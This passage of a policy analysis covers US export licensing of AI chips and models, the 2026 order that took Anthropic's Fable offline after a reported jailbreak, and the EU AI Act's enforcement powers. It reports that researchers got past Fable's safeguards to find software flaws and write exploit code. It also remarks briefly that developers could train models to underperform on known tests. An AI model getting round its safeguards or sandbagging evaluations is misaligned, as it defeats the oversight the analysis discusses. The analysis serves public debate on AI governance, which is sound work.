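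The charge of slowness has better support, though Warren's comparison of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023 leaves out 2024, for which BIS's report gives an average of 60 days. Nearly all the increase in the official figure therefore came before the Trump administration took office. The number of cases without an answer seems to have grown since then. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a US-China Business Council survey of companies that trade with China, found that only 30% believed BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies.

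The number of reviewers does not seem to be the main cause of delays. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China stall at the final approval stage, after the other departments have finished, while staff wait for guidance from BIS's leaders. Warren also asked whether the two lower appeal committees still meet regularly. If they don't, a department's objection can't be resolved, and the application waits.

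Delay of this kind does little for safety, because nobody is using the time to examine the product. It also favours companies with connections. Some in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, and smaller exporters may be unable to afford this. Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill from April 2026 that would require decisions within 90 days, explanations to applicants still waiting after 120 days, and figures published every quarter.

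### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall just within US limits. In April 2025 BIS told the company by letter that the chip needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. In July officials changed course and promised licences, though JCtrans reported soon afterwards that none had arrived. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China, and BIS began to issue licences.

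The arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The H20 brought in little money, partly because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's peak processing performance, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that it would review such applications case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. Exporters had to have the chips tested independently in the United States, and could send China no more than half the quantity they sold to American customers. The government then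 put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. Since Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for testing, the government could collect its share when they were imported and avoid taxing the export.

Supporters of these sales argued on security grounds that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grow. Opponents replied that a shortage of computing power was the main thing holding Chinese AI developers back. Either side could be right, but the 25% payment to the US Treasury has no bearing on the question. It doesn't make a chip less useful to China's military, and a chip that wouldn't help the military should not require a payment.

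The government has also traded restrictions for diplomatic concessions, which *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes as a departure from past practice. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to certain companies that listed firms own, to stop the listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the rule after trade talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 2027.

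If officials can sell or trade licences, they have a reason to require them for harmless products and to grant them for dangerous ones. Such deals also weaken other agencies' objections, because the Defense Department can object at every committee, but the last appeal is to the President, who may already have agreed to the sale. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. If AI models needed a licence, a president could similarly approve a release in exchange for a share of the developer's revenue or help with an unrelated policy.

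Smuggling shows a different weakness, since smugglers don't apply for licences and BIS therefore has no application to refuse. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from senators of both parties about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the full exchange.

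Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (AP, 2026). Senators also want to know what the government knew. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one Republican demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the department gave. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

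In November 2026 the government closed part of this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies. It also requires a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200 chips. In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, had directed and written the rule.

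### Encryption and the Bernstein case

The US government tried to license software long before it considered AI models. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, as a munition. Companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of ordinary university computers.

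Here, too, officials used licences to bargain. From the end of 1996 companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems, which would let the authorities read encrypted messages. The controls worked badly against free software. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread around the world over the internet. By the time prosecutors dropped their three-year investigation of Zimmermann, the program could not have been recalled, whatever they decided.

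Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the First Amendment protects it. By then the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing, and the judges examined the 90-day procedure. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the time limit did not bind the President, and that a rejected applicant could not go to court.

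The ruling did not become a lasting precedent, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed its rules to let anyone publish encryption source code after sending the authorities a copy or its web address. This replaced the licence with a duty to notify, which is close to Biber and Ruhl's notice-of-intent permit.

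### The model-weight rule of 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) added AI model weights to the list of controlled exports for the first time, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies could use exemptions for trusted countries, but BIS would normally refuse licence applications for exports that weren't exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some models that foreign developers had trained outside the United States.

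Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that open-weight models needed no licence. Publishing them could also raise the computing threshold at which closed models needed one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the control did not apply to a model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been subject to the control.

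The exemption makes more sense for keeping a secret than for preventing misuse. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one, but a company that needed a licence to send weights to its own data centre abroad could publish them irrevocably without one. It also avoided a conflict with the reasoning in Bernstein's case, because the government was not requiring permission to publish.

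The control never took practical effect because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in force. It also decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed the control on weights only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

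For 18 months, companies had to decide whether to follow a requirement that was still in the regulations but officials had promised not to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, including to Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS later found a serious risk of smuggling. Enforcing the rule might have exposed some suspicious sales earlier, but it would also have sent more applications to BIS, which was already failing to answer the ones it had.

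### How little the courts can review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export licensing from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by US agencies. The exemption also lets BIS change its rules without first seeking public comment. Clinton's order gives applicants no right to go to court either. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but courts will not review whether BIS weighed the evidence sensibly. An export licence therefore barely qualifies as a permit under Biber and Ruhl's definition, which requires judicial review.

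Two kinds of lawsuit remain. A company can argue that BIS has plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but this is very hard to win. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel tried after BIS put it on the Entity List, and a federal appeals court denied it an injunction in 2022. Or someone can claim a breach of the Constitution, as Bernstein did. Someone could also bring such a claim against an order to stop a model's release, like the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Its chances are uncertain, because model weights are long lists of numbers that people do not read, so a court may not protect them as it would source code.

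The case for keeping judges out is that licensing decisions often rely on secret intelligence, and a long public trial could reveal it or leave a dangerous sale unresolved. But export licensing has become slow with hardly any lawsuits, even though critics of US environmental review blame the courts for delays in that process. An exporter whose application has waited for a year cannot easily ask a judge to order a decision, so BIS's leaders risk little by leaving it unanswered.

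## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review and an order that stopped a release

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-licensing letter to force a frontier AI model off the market three days after its launch. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Developers now have to plan for both, and people disagree about whether together they amount to a permission regime.

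### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that asked developers to run safety tests and to report on models with possible military uses. The White House's attitude toward AI rules changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to let them repair their own systems first.

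By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. But Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, seemed to want a permission regime. On 6 May he spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

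The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and called it off hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and feared it "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026). He had reportedly just spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and his AI adviser David Sacks, which gave the heads of two companies that build frontier models a private say in how the government would review them. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said Sacks "hated" the draft. The final version shortened the review period to 30 days, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes.

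### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which collects electronic intelligence) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

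The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no standard for models to meet, and it gives no agency the power to extend the 30 days or forbid a release. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the review.

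On the day of the signing, Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" the creation of a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's wording is weaker. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The section therefore creates no licensing power, but it doesn't remove powers that agencies have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The order thus left intact the Commerce Department's control over exports, which comes from an Act of Congress.

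### Fable's launch and withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to customers everywhere. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners could use it, for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testing organisations had spent thousands of hours beforehand trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study them.

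It is unclear what the government had agreed to. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company told officials the launch date several times and they did not object. Anthropic itself maintains that the government explicitly approved Fable's deployment, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said officials had presented the launch to Anthropic as the first test of the new executive order. But the framework was not due until August. In June there was no fixed waiting period, and no agency was responsible for giving a final answer.

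On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning.

On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

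### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same tool his department had used on Nvidia's chip sales to China. The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carries its account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reasons.

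The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

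The shutdown therefore depended on Anthropic's inability to verify citizenship. A developer that could do so might have kept serving American customers under the same letter. That would have been a strange result for a safety measure, because an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool as easily as a foreign one.

The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models without a licence, even in the company's offices in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare analysis, that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted these employees after two weeks, at first only for Mythos.

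### Was Fable dangerous?

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It found a report it believed was the basis for the decision and checked the findings. Fable had identified several software flaws for Amazon's researchers and had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models found the same flaws. All eight models in the comparison could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this evidence, the reported jailbreak added almost nothing to what anyone could already do.

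Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but independent specialists largely agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

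The government based its case partly on Anthropic's behavior. Sacks claimed that officials had asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from.

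Officials also saw Mythos as a special case. One told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set and so were not national security threats. This helps explain why the government worried about what another jailbreak might reveal, given the underlying model's abilities, while Anthropic focused on how little the reported one had revealed. It was reasonable to worry that outsiders had found a weakness within three days, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. But Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks at launch, and it doubted that any developer could prevent them all. It argued that if one such finding justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

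There may have been other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. A stronger filter on Fable would not address that concern, but a list of approved Mythos users might, and Lutnick later introduced one. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-licensing bureau BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The government has not published the evaluation.

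The public evidence points to a false block, because the finding that prompted the order applied to many other models that stayed on sale. A secret assessment could change that judgement. But the government approved Fable's return after Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness, which suggests the weakness was at least a large part of the reason for the order.

### Stretching export law to cover a chatbot

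Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used this second provision to restrict foreigners from every country, including close allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

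The main legal difficulty is whether someone who types a question into a hosted model has received an export. BIS had long said that users of cloud services do not receive an export, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

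Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access may give away some of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to reverse engineering, in which engineers laboriously work out a program's source code from the machine-readable version. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version as an export, so a slow and imperfect route to the technology is apparently not enough to make access an export.

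Rozenshtein found the order more defensible. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop controlled products, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helped a foreigner build one might count as an export, even if ordinary access to the model did not. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, the factual point on which the two sides disagreed.

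The June letter was also procedurally weak. Kessler told Congress that it had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and that the law did not require this review. The government could therefore stop a product that hundreds of millions of people could use with less review than it needed to decide on a single shipment of sensors.

On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that Congress requires for controls on emerging technology. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada who had used Fable, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had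 exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week after that.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they held talks with the government almost every day to try to show that the company had already dealt with the jailbreak. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and demanded further changes, a US official told Axios. The Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also joined the technical discussions, and the agency heads gave their approval one after another.

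One cabinet secretary, acting on the president's direction, stopped the models in a day, but several agencies had to be satisfied before the models could return. This matches Tsebelis's theory of veto players, because the shutdown had become the status quo and each additional agency made it harder to change.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again worldwide the next day.

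Anthropic has publicly described one technical change it had made, which was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained after the relaunch that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

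Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the version that the government forced offline. This does not quite contradict their earlier demand for more fixes, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests. It agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. In the 30 June letter, the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's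 lawyers point out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

The settlement looks much like one of Biber and Ruhl's specific permits, with conditions negotiated for a single applicant. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

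### GPT-5.6 and the choice of trusted partners

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The government had asked for the restriction, and OpenAI complied without a letter. The company called it a "short-term step" and the best path to a wider release within weeks, while officials worked out a "repeatable process". It had also complained that such reviews were not sustainable. A week later the public release was still on hold, and the company was in daily technical talks with officials. The wider release came in July.

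No published rule obliged OpenAI to agree, but the government had disabled a competitor's best product two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. At the House hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

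Limiting a model to trusted partners makes sense when the danger is hacking, since banks, hospitals and power companies get a few weeks' head start on criminals. But it also makes being a partner valuable, because a security company with access can offer customers something its competitors can't, and a foreign ally without access has to wait. The executive order had the developer and the government choose partners together, but Lutnick had final authority over the choice for Mythos. Gold Eagle, a government programme, reportedly also has a role. Officials have published no criteria for selecting partners, so favouritism is possible even if none has occurred yet.

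### The framework nobody can read

The agencies finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The executive order called for classified tests, which makes sense because developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help an attacker. The order did not call for the rest of the framework to be secret. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and what a developer can do about an unfavourable result without revealing any test questions.

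Smaller developers have complained about the arrangement. Secrecy probably hurts them most, because a large company can ask officials what they want. By the end of June, Anthropic had worked with the White House and several departments for ten weeks, and OpenAI had daily meetings. A start-up about to finish its first powerful model has no such contacts and cannot look up the rules. It also might not survive three weeks without its main product.

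A regulator that doesn't publish its standard also gives up the advantage that Henry and Ottaviani found in announcing one before research begins. A developer that doesn't know the target may test too little or give up on a safe product, and the regulator can always ask for more testing.

### The accord of 29 September and its deadlines

On 29 September the White House presented an agreement with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), together with an executive order on "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits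 and oversight by company boards. Amazon, whose report had led to the June order, was not among the six.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. They came out of a meeting with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

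| What the company will have | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

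None of these commitments requires a company to delay a release, even if its auditor finds a serious problem, and none sets a deadline for the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. The audits could still be useful if they produce evidence the government would not otherwise see, but a commitment to hire an auditor doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will read the results.

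The membership of the task force may matter as much as the deadlines. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic during an earlier dispute. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts the dispute and reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. There is no proof of that, and the bypass was real; several companies besides Amazon had also contacted the government. But an official who wanted to punish a developer could send the same kind of letter without having to give a reason.

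### Is this a licensing system in practice?

Many observers think that releasing a frontier model now requires government permission in practice. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. R Street, which opposes licensing AI, said the order that stopped the release was the preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, with even less process. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that the administration may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice without admitting it. It added of the models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Spencer Fane called the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

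The White House denies it. Sacks pointed to the text of the executive order, and Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security. Officials can also argue that the June order was an emergency measure against one model and they lifted it within three weeks.

The American system is better classified by what happens when officials do nothing than by either side's label. Unlike a new drug, Fable went on sale without a licence, and it would have stayed on sale if Amazon had not called. By that test, the system is a set of veto points. Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit gives the same result, because no statute makes it unlawful to release an AI model without approval.

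But the system also lacks an assurance that makes ordinary veto points tolerable for companies. Under a notice-of-intent rule, an operator that hears no objection in time can proceed with some confidence. Anthropic gave notice several times and heard no objection, but the government still stopped the model three days after launch. A prudent company will therefore seek explicit approval even though the law doesn't require it. In June, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to "go through the administration".

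The claim is mostly right for the few large companies at the frontier, at least in June and July, and wrong for everyone else. It also fits hosted models much better than open weights. Once a developer has published its weights without telling anyone, a letter can't stop them from spreading, and export rules exempt some software that is already widely available. The informal system therefore most constrains developers who keep control of their models and talk to the government.

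The executive order and the licence letter differ on most of the features that describe a release rule:

| Feature | Voluntary review under the executive order | Licence letter from the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The developer; the NSA decides only which models the review covers | The Commerce Secretary |
| How many must agree | Nobody outside the company | One official can stop a model; in June several agencies had to agree before it returned |
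| What silence means | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead until a letter arrives, then access stays blocked for foreigners |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Nobody, on paper | The department asserts a risk, then the developer must satisfy it |
| When the decision comes | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At any time, including after launch |

The secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the system works. Outsiders don't know the threshold for a covered model, or whether it rises as ordinary models improve. If the threshold stays fixed, the review will eventually apply to nearly every new model. The review could miss risk that builds up gradually if the threshold rises with the market. The government also hasn't explained whether it compares a model with those already available, which was the central issue in the dispute over Fable.

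Without the criteria, outsiders cannot estimate how often the reviewers make mistakes. The public learned of the Fable order because users suddenly lost a popular product. There might be no visible sign if officials persuaded a developer to postpone an unannounced model, or if they examined a dangerous model and let it through.

Rozenshtein concluded in June that Congress has to supply the standards and the procedure if the government wants to allow or block frontier models. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived: a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Several bills now in Congress would replace the current arrangement. Until one passes, the strongest check on releasing an American AI model is a private letter that the Commerce Secretary can send quickly.

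## The European Union: no prior approval, but many authorities that can stop a model

A developer can release a frontier model in the European Union without prior approval, as it can in the United States. But a published EU law, the AI Act of 2024, sets out when officials may stop a model and what they must do first. Its strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could damage public health, security or society on a large scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. National authorities apply older laws to AI services, and an Italian privacy regulator took a major chatbot offline more than three years before the Commission had the power to do so.

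### What a developer must do before and after launch

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US rule on model weights. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply, but the developer can still release the model.

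Article 55 lists those duties. Developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and the computers that hold it.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives detailed guidance that developers can follow to show that they comply. Developers that don't follow it must convince the Commission in some other way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta refused in 2025. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and confirms its safety framework at least two weeks before launch. It then carries out a full risk assessment. If the model fails the company's own standard, the company adds safeguards and assesses it again.

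Signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before launch, according to the law firm BCLP. They don't have to wait for a reply, so the AI Office gets a warning but not the guaranteed period for objecting that a notice-of-intent permit provides.

After launch, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). BCLP puts the limit at two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

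### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with informal technical talks and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal powers become progressively more severe.

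| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Demand safety records and other information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluate the model | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents were insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require measures | Tell the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk | To demand risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
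| Restrict or recall | Ask the developer to limit access to the model, withdraw it or recall it | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Impose up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer was at fault and has had a chance to respond |

*Article 91* and *Article 92* let the Commission demand documents and test models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it in order to test the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which dangers they were looking for.

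The recall power is weaker than it sounds. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a recall, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that fails to comply. The highest fine for a large company equals about 11 days of its worldwide sales. A developer with a very profitable model might pay the fine rather than recall the model, unless it expected further fines or wanted to stay on good terms with the Commission.

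The July regulation adds a faster route. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition may be easy to meet, since a company that releases a plainly dangerous model has probably failed in its duty to reduce the risks.

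The interim power is the closest European equivalent to the letter that took Anthropic's Fable offline, but the Commission has to identify a breach of a published law. Before fining a developer, it must also disclose its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

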